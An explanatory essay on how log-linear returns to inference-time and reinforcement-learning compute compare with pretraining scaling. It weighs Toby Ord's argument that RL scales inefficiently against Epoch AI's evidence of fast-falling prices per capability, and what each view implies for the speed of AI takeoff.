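# Log-linear returns to inference and reinforcement-learning compute, and what they imply for AI takeoff

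## Three ways to spend compute, and what log-linear returns mean

Returns to compute are log-linear when multiplying the compute by a given factor always raises a system's score by the same amount. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to build or run the system. If a tenfold increase brings ten more points on a test, then twenty points take a hundredfold increase and thirty points a thousandfold one. Since 2024, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved in roughly this way through two fairly new methods, thinking for longer when they answer and training for longer by trial and error.

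Log-linear returns matter to forecasts of AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. How much they slow takeoff depends a good deal on what the compute is used for. A slow takeoff seems likely if each further gain takes several times as much compute as the one before, but AI progressed quickly during the years when the older way of training models had similarly rising compute requirements.

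### Paying once and paying at every use

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its parameters, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to estimate the compute this takes. Running a model with N parameters over one token takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. By this estimate, Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train.

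Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a check shows which attempts succeeded, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Mathematics and programming suit RL well because a program can do the checking. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI continued o1's RL training on difficult coding problems to produce a version that entered a programming olympiad.

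Inference is running the finished model. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and every token requires another pass through the parameters. Developers can also have the model answer the same question many times and then choose among the answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports scores on the AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest American high-school mathematics students. Without any change to its parameters, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the consensus of 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

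Pretraining and RL training leave their results in the parameters, so a developer pays for them once and can then serve any number of customers. The thinking behind one answer does nothing for the next question, unless somebody trains a model on it. Kaplan and colleagues' estimates show where the balance lies. Training costs 6N per token and running costs 2N, so a model has used as much compute in service as in pretraining once it has processed three tokens for every token it trained on. For Chinchilla that is 4.2 trillion tokens, or 4.2 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Make the answers thirty times as long and the two bills are equal after only 140 million answers. (The estimate leaves out a cost that grows with the length of text the model has to keep in view, so it understates the price of long thinking.)

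Thirty is a realistic multiple. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared an early reasoning model from the AI company Anthropic with the ordinary model it was probably built from, and found that the reasoning model could make good use of chains of thought about thirty times longer. He estimates that RL added roughly one percent to the cost of training that first round of reasoning models, so the extra thinking was a far larger expense than the RL. In a companion essay, *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord adds that companies cannot spread inference costs over more customers, since more customers mean more questions to think about.

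Developers have long traded training compute against inference compute. The usual rule for pretraining, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many models are trained on far more text than the rule recommends. Their developers deliberately use extra training compute to get a small model that takes little compute to run.

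### The pattern in pretraining

Researchers measure pretraining by the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in text it has not seen before. As compute grows, the loss falls along a curve close to a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the compute, A is a constant that sets the scale, and the exponent α determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. E is the floor that the loss approaches. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, interprets E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor. The curve has been reliable enough to use for planning. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

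Multiplying compute by k multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by k^(−α). Halving that part therefore takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is a huge multiple when α is small. If α is 0.05, the multiple is 2^20, a little over a million.

| Exponent α | Part above the floor that remains after 10 times the compute | After 100 times | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | 79% | about 1,050,000 times |
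| 0.15 | 71% | 50% | about 100 times |

Both exponents come from the literature, and they differ more because of how the curves were fitted than because of the models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published values. Nearly all the studies that fit a curve with no floor, including Kaplan and colleagues', find an exponent of about 0.05, which applies to the whole loss. The Chinchilla paper's exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the part of the loss above a floor of 1.69.

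For a model whose loss is 2.5, the curve without a floor predicts a loss of about 2.0 with a hundred times the compute, and the curve with a floor predicts about 2.1. With a million times the compute, they predict 1.25 and 1.8. A loss of 1.25 is well below the supposed entropy of text, so the two curves cannot both hold at that scale. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their line had to flatten before reaching zero.

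The fitted exponent can vary even within one set of experiments. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* fitted a single power law to its own training runs and got exponents between 0.048 and 0.074, depending on how high a floor the fit allowed. The sum of two power laws fitted better, with a steep one (exponent about 0.2) dominating in small runs and a shallow one (about 0.03) dominating in larger runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, accordingly treats the law as a local empirical model and warns against reading it as a theorem.

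A power law in the loss differs slightly from log-linear returns, but with exponents this small the two are hard to tell apart. When α ln C is small, C^(−α) is approximately 1 − α ln C, which is a straight line in the logarithm of compute. For an exponent of 0.05 and a hundredfold increase in compute, the power law leaves 79% of the loss and the straight line leaves 77%. People who had followed pretraining were used to seeing steady gains from multiplying compute.

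### Two charts from September 2024

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with two charts that set off the present debate. Both show o1's accuracy on the AIME with a single attempt at each problem. The horizontal axis shows RL training compute in the left-hand chart and compute used for thinking at test time in the right-hand chart. Accuracy rises steadily in both. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers on them.

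Without numbers on the compute axes, a reader cannot tell how many dollars or operations the gains required, but can still work out the relative increases in compute. Ord found that each axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100, and a version of the charts that OpenAI later published with relative numbers confirms this. Over that range, accuracy in the thinking chart rises from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for RL training is only about half as steep.

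On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. Now follow the thinking chart from left to right, and call the compute at its left edge one unit. At one unit the model gets 20% of the problems right, at ten units about 50%, and at a hundred units about 80%. The first 30 points cost nine extra units and the next 30 cost ninety. In general, with accuracy S in percent,

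C = 10^((S − 20)/30)

and S sits in the exponent, which is what it means for cost to rise exponentially. Each further percentage point multiplies the bill by about 1.08, and a doubling of compute is worth about nine points. Redrawn on an ordinary axis, the straight line becomes a curve that shoots up near the left edge and then bends over, with half of the whole gain in the first tenth of the chart.

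The o1 charts are easy to misread because most people know logarithmic charts from the opposite case. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares them with charts of Moore's law, the long growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In those charts the vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line that looks modest represents exponential progress. The o1 charts instead put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, which means that the steady gains they show require exponentially more compute. The terminology adds to the confusion, because statisticians call this kind of chart linear-log, while the returns it shows are called log-linear.

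Three further cautions apply to any chart of this kind:

- The line is straight only in the middle. No model can score above 100%, so the full curve is a stretched S, and the straight part usually runs from about 20% to about 80%.
- A straight line is no proof of clever thinking. Forethought points to experiments in which researchers simply ran a model hundreds or thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer, and their charts had much the same shape.
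- Height means little without position. When OpenAI's next model, o3, far outscored o1 on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, its most expensive setting used over a thousand times the compute of o1's cheapest. OpenAI had published no results for the two models at equal cost.

Better methods can change such a chart in several ways. They can shift the whole line to the left, which reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor, though the compute needed still grows exponentially with the score. They can also make the line steeper, which helps more because each further gain then takes a smaller multiple of compute. Forethought's example is alpha-beta pruning, an old technique that lets chess programs skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. It halves the exponent in the compute needed to search ahead, which doubles the slope. Finally, better methods can raise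 the plateau, so that programs can reach scores that no amount of compute would have achieved before.

### Recalcitrance and takeoff

Much of the vocabulary for connecting such curves with takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). His relation, as a reading group's summary called *Superintelligence 6* gives it, is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

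Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, whether by human engineers or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A fast takeoff needs optimization power that is very large compared with recalcitrance. This can happen because recalcitrance falls or because optimization power grows faster than recalcitrance does. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply after the crossover, his term for the point where the system itself contributes most of the optimization power.

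The relation is a toy model. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to a critical review of the book, stresses that Bostrom offered his equations as illustration and treated intelligence as a single number for simplicity. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2017) objects that the quantities have no units, and shows that growth which would be exponential under constant recalcitrance can become linear if recalcitrance rises along with intelligence. Benthall mistakenly writes that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance; the chapter describes diminishing returns to public health and diet, probably to education, and, once the easiest gains are used up, to drugs that enhance cognition.

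On the o1 chart, intelligence can be roughly measured as accuracy on the AIME, effort as compute, and recalcitrance as the extra compute needed to gain one percentage point. On the straight part of the line, recalcitrance is always about 8% of the compute the model is already using. If compute at the left edge is 1 unit, recalcitrance rises a hundredfold, from 0.08 units there to 8 units at the right edge, while accuracy goes from 20% to 80%. Log-linear returns therefore mean that recalcitrance grows in proportion to the compute already in use. Progress then keeps a constant pace only if compute grows exponentially, as it did through the years of pretraining.

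Exam points are a poor unit for measuring capability, because nobody knows whether going from 70% to 80% on the AIME matters as much for takeoff as going from 20% to 30%. A curve that flattens on one test may still rise steeply on a harder one.

This raises two questions. The first is whether the o1 charts repeat the pattern seen in pretraining, where each further gain takes more compute than the last. They look as if they do, but OpenAI wrote at the time that the constraints on the new approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", and RL training started from so small a base that its first large multiples took very little compute. The second is whether the new ways of spending compute change how fast a takeoff should be expected to be. If developers have to pay for long thinking at every use, it would be a heavy expense for a laboratory that wanted to run thousands of AI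 researchers. The expense would matter much less if the price of a given level of performance kept falling, or if developers could train the results of long thinking back into the model and pay for them once.

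## The view that the new gains repeat the old pattern of rising cost

Toby Ord has made the fullest case that the o1 charts repeat the pattern of pretraining. He thinks each gain from RL takes a larger multiple of compute than it did in pretraining, and that laboratories could overlook this while they were spending almost nothing on RL. Most of the gains from RL also came through longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every question. If Ord is right, part of the rapid progress after September 2024 came from a one-off gain that developers have already mostly used up.

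### Two slopes on the same exam

On the o1 charts, accuracy on the AIME rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times the RL training compute. Ord rounds this to a slope half as steep for RL as for inference. RL then needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the compute through inference and 10,000 times through RL.

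The rounding slightly overstates how much compute RL needs. Thirty-three points over two orders of magnitude is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate the sixty-point climb takes about 4,300 times the compute. A longer curve gives a result closer to Ord's figure. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed accuracy on another version of the AIME over four orders of magnitude of RL training compute, the first three for o1 and the fourth for o3. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate the sixty-point climb takes about 7,400 times the compute.

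The slope of the thinking line is common. Ord finds about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a mock AIME and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI puzzles. But for other combinations of model and test, scores flatten out below 80% or rise less steeply.

Ord knows of no RL curves from OpenAI for other tests, so he compares released models. OpenAI wrote that o3 had added an order of magnitude in training compute. If RL's line is half as steep as the line for inference, that increase should raise scores as much as multiplying inference compute by √10, or about 3.2. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, and on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. The GPT-5 comparison is weak support because Ord assumes that GPT-5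 received another tenfold increase in RL. Successive models also differ in their data and training methods. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls the framing useful but the slope data thin.

### The price of a GPT-sized jump

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before. To work out what the same jump would take through inference or RL, Ord uses an estimate that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Andy Jones found this relationship in work on board games in 2021, and Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI arrived at it in 2023. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, six instead of three, so the same jump takes a millionfold increase in RL compute.

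| Route | Compute needed for a GPT-sized jump | Part of the jump that a tenfold increase brings |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 times | one half |
| Thinking | 1,000 times | one third |
| RL training | 1,000,000 times | one sixth |

Ord calls RL's scaling "breathtakingly inefficient", but he also calls the millionfold figure an educated guess, and errors in the guess grow quickly because they are in an exponent. Using the slopes from the o1 charts, the jump takes about 285,000 times the RL compute. If a hundredfold increase in RL compute had the same effect as a hundredfold increase in inference compute, the jump would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

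Figures from December 2026 allow a rough check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper, compares pretraining loss with an overall index of capability. He stresses that loss does not reflect the RL stage at all. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI increased pretraining about tenfold, has a clearly lower loss and scores 137.

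A tenfold increase in pretraining therefore added about ten points over GPT-4o. The first round of RL and long thinking added 15.5 points, and the next tenfold increase in RL, together with more thinking, added 6.5. By Ord's rates, a tenfold increase in RL is worth a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, and a tenfold increase in thinking is worth two thirds as much, so the two together should match it. Three models are too few to establish these rates, and their developers changed more than compute between them. Still, the figures provide no evidence that Ord underestimates RL, and most of the gain from RL and thinking came from the first step, which used the least compute.

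### Why the first multiples cost almost nothing

By Ord's estimate, laboratories had already increased RL compute about a millionfold by the autumn of 2025, and in doing so had at most doubled the cost of training. This was possible because RL began as a tiny addition to a very large bill. Let r be RL compute as a fraction of pretraining compute. Training then costs 1 + r times the pretraining bill, and a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

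(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training cost before | Total after ten times the RL | Factor by which the total rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Every row shows the same improvement, which is about 15 points on the AIME as long as the log-linear trend holds. Letting the model think three times as long would give the same gain. The first row is Ord's illustration of the step from o1 to o3. A company that pays 9% more for training, once, and so avoids tripling the cost of every answer gets a very good deal. Once spending on RL has caught up with spending on pretraining, the same improvement multiplies the training bill by 5.5, and later ones each multiply it by nearly ten.

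A second millionfold increase would therefore cost close to a million times as much as a whole training run does now. Ord illustrates this with Grok 4, which xAI trained in a data centre with 200,000 chips. xAI would have to replace each chip with five new data centres of that size, and the run would use as much electricity as the world produces in five years. Epoch AI estimates, partly from vague public statements by xAI, that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. A million times that is about $490 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year.

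### RL's share of the compute

How soon the cheap gains from RL end depends on how close RL compute is to pretraining compute, and most leading developers do not disclose that ratio. The main exception in 2025 was the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a May 2025 analysis, Epoch AI used an estimate that the RL training of DeepSeek's R1, a model about as good as o1, took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million, or roughly 20% of what DeepSeek spent on pretraining the base model. The equivalent figure was less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Those two models were first trained on reasoning written by stronger models, so they are a poor guide to how much RL the first reasoning models required.

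Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company's spending on RL was still small and that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". Companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

Epoch forecast that RL compute could keep growing at the rate seen from o1 to o3, tenfold in about four months, for perhaps a year. It would then be limited by total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If RL compute was at R1's level and the largest training runs used 10^26 operations, the gap was a factor of about 170. RL compute growing a thousandfold a year would close that gap in about eleven months, even with the largest runs growing fourfold a year. After that, RL compute could grow no faster than total training compute.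 At 15 points for each tenfold increase, annual gains on an exam like the AIME would fall from 45 points to nine. Epoch also warned that developers might run short of suitably hard and varied problems before they ran short of chips.

The first sign of parity between RL and pretraining compute came within two months. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. A chart at the launch showed RL level with pretraining. The chart may measure time on the chips. If so, RL took far fewer operations than pretraining, because chips are less busy when a model writes its attempts token by token than when it reads finished text.

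Estimates from 2026 differ widely. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published in January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put post-training (RL and the other stages after pretraining) at around 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably below 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. They also report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, which is consistent with the nearly equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3. In February, Ord thought the leading laboratories could still increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute.

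Smaller companies that start from somebody else's pretrained model have used much more compute for RL and other post-training than went into pretraining. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, increased RL twentyfold for its model Composer 1.5, and Digital Applied reports that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Cursor's own RL and other post-training used 85% of the compute budget. If pretraining accounts for the remaining 15%, RL and other post-training used almost six times as much compute as pretraining, and another tenfold increase in them would multiply total compute by about 8.7.

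### Better answers or longer ones

Ord's second argument concerns how RL raises scores. RL might teach a model to give better answers of the same length, or it might teach the model to make use of more thinking. Only the second adds to the cost of every answer.

Ord separates the gain from RL training from the gain from longer thinking by comparing two models. One is Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and the other is the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, commonly called Sonnet 3.6, which he presumes to be its base. He plots the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it generates, on a logarithmic axis, and fits a line to them. He then extends the line to the left to estimate what the reasoning model would have scored with as few tokens as the base model used. The difference between that score and the base model's is the gain from RL at equal length,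 and the rest of the improvement comes from longer thinking.

On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, RL added 6 percentage points at equal output length and longer thinking added 28, or 82% of the total gain. On GPQA Diamond, RL added 9 points and longer thinking added 15, or 63% of the total. On a mock AIME, the gains were 4 and 45 points, with 92% from longer thinking. The AIME split overstates thinking's share because the base model scored near zero, where the trend cannot be a straight line, but Ord finds that RL's share is still substantially smaller with an S-shaped curve. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better base model than Sonnet 3.6, RL's share would be smaller still.

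Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier split the gain about equally between RL and inference. They turned off the reasoning model's thinking and attributed the remaining advantage to RL. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote chains of thought about twice as long as its base model's, so part of the gain they attributed to RL came from extra length.

RL taught the model to use chains thirty times as long, and without it the 28 points on MATH would have been out of reach too, so Ord's percentages do not mean that developers could have skipped RL and kept most of the gain. Epoch adds in its reply that RL lets models do tasks they could not have done before with any amount of thinking. Ord accepts that RL made longer thinking possible, but his argument is about the expense of that thinking. The share of the gain that comes from longer thinking may also have grown since. *Two Kinds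 of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes newer models that keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used on a task in training.

### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, Ord looks for a cause of RL's poor returns by calculating how much information the training supplies.

In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each prediction. Once it has learned how common each token is, it has about 11 bits left to gain, and once it can also use the preceding text, about 3. Ord checks this last figure against GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10^12 parameters and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. That many parameters can store 3 × 10^13 bits, which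 is also 3 bits per token.

In RL on tasks with a pass-or-fail check, the model writes a whole chain of thought and then receives only a pass or a fail. That result carries at most one bit of information, and less if it was predictable. A model that succeeds 90% of the time gains about 0.47 bits per attempt, and one that succeeds 99% of the time gains 0.08. DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME task in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. At those lengths, RL provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, at least 30,000 times less information per token than pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which raises the ratio to about three million.

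These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord says they may matter less than they seem to. A check can give partial credit, though he doubts that a model would learn more than a few useful bits from it. One bit about whether a program works may also be worth more than the exact wording of a hasty online comment. His best guess is that RL loses breadth more than depth. Pretraining taught models thousands of skills that nobody had specifically targeted. RL can make a system better than the best humans at Go but leave it unable to play tic-tac-toe. If so, gains on the tests that developers train for would be weaker evidence than before about a model's other abilities.

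The size of the information gap cannot by itself explain the shallow slope. If RL needed 30,000 times as much compute for every lesson, its line on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but stay just as steep. The slope changes only if the disadvantage grows during training, as it does when attempts get longer. Suppose the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far. Total compute then grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many attempts. Gains that follow the logarithm of the number of attempts then rise half as steeply when plotted against compute. This would explain a slope half as steep as pretraining's, but Ord's exchange rates imply that RL's slope is only a third as steep.

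Engineers have also begun to get more than one bit of information out of an attempt. Cursor explains in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that a single reward at the end is a noisy guide to which step went wrong. Its engineers therefore insert a short hint at the point of a mistake, such as a list of the available tools where the model had called one that did not exist. They then train the model, without the hint, to match the token probabilities it gives with the hint. The model thus gets detailed feedback on that step as well as the reward for the whole attempt. Cursor does not report how much compute the method saves.

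### What Ord infers for timelines

Ord's conclusion about the pace of progress is milder than his figures for RL might suggest. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of his essays, he says that growing compute has boosted AI progress since 2020 and that he expects this boost to halve. Compute would still matter, but the skill of researchers would matter more than it has in recent years. He leaves open that a new way of using compute may arrive in time, as successive technologies kept Moore's law going.

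His exchange rates fit this estimate. If the gains from each kind of compute are proportional to its logarithm and add up, the best way to divide a budget is in proportion to the gain from a tenfold increase in each kind. Those gains are a half for pretraining, a sixth for RL and a third for inference, which gives the 3:1:2 ratio that Ord tentatively suggests. RL would then get a quarter of the training compute.

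Research on small models gives similar shares. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint scaling law in which the best share for RL rises from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, but in its model RL's share eventually falls as the budget grows.

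On the same assumptions, a laboratory that multiplied all three kinds of compute by ten would gain a full GPT-sized jump. If it had run out of text and could not extend pretraining, tenfold increases in RL and thinking would still bring half a jump, or half the combined gain. That share is in line with Ord's estimate for the tailwind, which he offers as a judgment and does not derive. Half a jump is also what a tenfold increase in pretraining alone brought in the years up to GPT-4. So by Ord's numbers, RL and thinking together can keep up the old rate of progress per order of magnitude, as long as someone will pay for the thinking at every use. Epoch's main reply is that the price of any given level of performance falls fast enough to make this expense temporary.

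### The prediction and the models of 2026

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the original version of his essay, Ord predicted in October 2025 that a tenfold increase in RL might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A month later he thought one or two jumps were possible, with ten or a hundred times as much RL. By February 2026 he expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027.

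The claim about cost has held up fairly well. Cursor passed parity and, after Composer 2.5, began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, as one would expect once RL on the old base had become expensive. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, said at Cornell in November that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly moving out of reach for many researchers because of the resources it required, much as pretraining had by early 2023. Total compute is also growing too slowly to restore the early pace of RL scaling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, whereas RL compute grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3.

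The largest laboratories nevertheless have more room to scale up RL than the ratio of RL to pretraining compute suggests. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At the rental prices that Epoch AI used in 2025, 10^26 operations cost about $200 million. Epoch puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, so a run of that size would cost about half a percent of a year's spending at that rate.

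A run ten times as large would take 5% and one a hundred times as large would take half, not counting the experiments that lead up to it, which are considerable. At three companies that Epoch AI examined, final training runs used only a minority of research and development compute. Anthropic could thus manage one more tenfold increase in RL after parity, and perhaps most of a second. At Ord's rates, two such increases would bring a third of a GPT-sized jump.

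Ord's doubts about training as a whole have held up less well. He wrote in October 2025 that pretraining had stalled and that, with RL near its limit, developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. But the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 kept falling. 机器之心's report describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November that had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and was markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A falling loss can come from better data and methods as well as more compute, and McCandlish's figure suggests that methods accounted for much of the fall. Capabilities did not stall in 2026, but Ord had forecast little slowing that year and an appreciable slowdown only from 2027.

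## The view that falling prices outrun diminishing returns

A log-linear chart shows how one model performs with different amounts of compute at one date. A year later, a newer model can usually reach the same scores for a fraction of the price. In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI grants that long thinking costs money every time it is used and can be expensive at first. But it argues that the expense may not last, because the price of any given level of performance falls so quickly.

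With logarithmic returns, a steady fall in price produces a steady rise in scores. Suppose a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the cost of getting the same result falls by a factor f every year. A buyer whose budget never changes then gains

b × log₁₀(f) points a year

For o1's thinking compute, b is about 30 points per tenfold increase, so a fourfold yearly fall in price adds about 18 points a year and a tenfold fall adds 30. Constant progress still takes exponentially more compute, or equivalent improvements in methods, but buyers do not have to spend more each year.

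### Where the savings come from

Part of the saving comes from smaller models, since a model a tenth the size costs about a tenth as much per token. Better training lets small models match the large ones of a year or two earlier. One common method is distillation, in which developers train the small model on reasoning written by a stronger model.

Engineers also make each token cheaper without changing what the model can do. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Other methods save memory, which often limits how many users a chip can serve at once. They compress the stored record of the text so far, move it to cheaper memory, or let the model use only part of it.

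Models can also learn to reason more briefly. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and models have become better at solving problems in a single pass, without written reasoning. Epoch notes that this single-pass improvement may depend on larger models, which cost more per token, so it could reduce the savings from using small models.

The last source is better chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer chips have improved all three. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures a fall in price.

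Epoch's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score, almost nine times fewer. All of the saving came from this shorter reasoning. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were about three times as expensive, the cost fell only about threefold. At that pace, it would fall about fivefold in a year.

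### How fast prices fall

In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that prices generally fall "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold per year. Its older estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score. Epoch no longer considers that estimate good evidence, because it tracked the price per token and did not account for how many tokens a reasoning model uses.

Roodman (2026) fixed this in *The plunging price of thought* by tracking the total cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, and give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. An OpenAI model from January 2025 reached that score for about 30 cents a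 question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

The rate varied around this average, from 7- to 10-fold a year on the game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Prices also do not always fall smoothly. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

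Comparisons between individual models can show even faster price falls. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, then less than three months old, at about 15% of the cost per task. In July, *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier, at about a third of the cost. Differences this large within weeks probably come partly from how companies set their prices, as well as from better technology.

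Economists who study the whole market find that prices fall much more slowly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that list prices, adjusted for capability, speed and other features, fall by about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the quality-adjusted price roughly halved each year.

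| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of a given capability, a rough judgement | 5 to 10-fold |
| Roodman, September 2026 | Lowest cost of reaching a given test score | 13-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List prices, weighted by use and adjusted for quality | 3.3-fold |
| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold |

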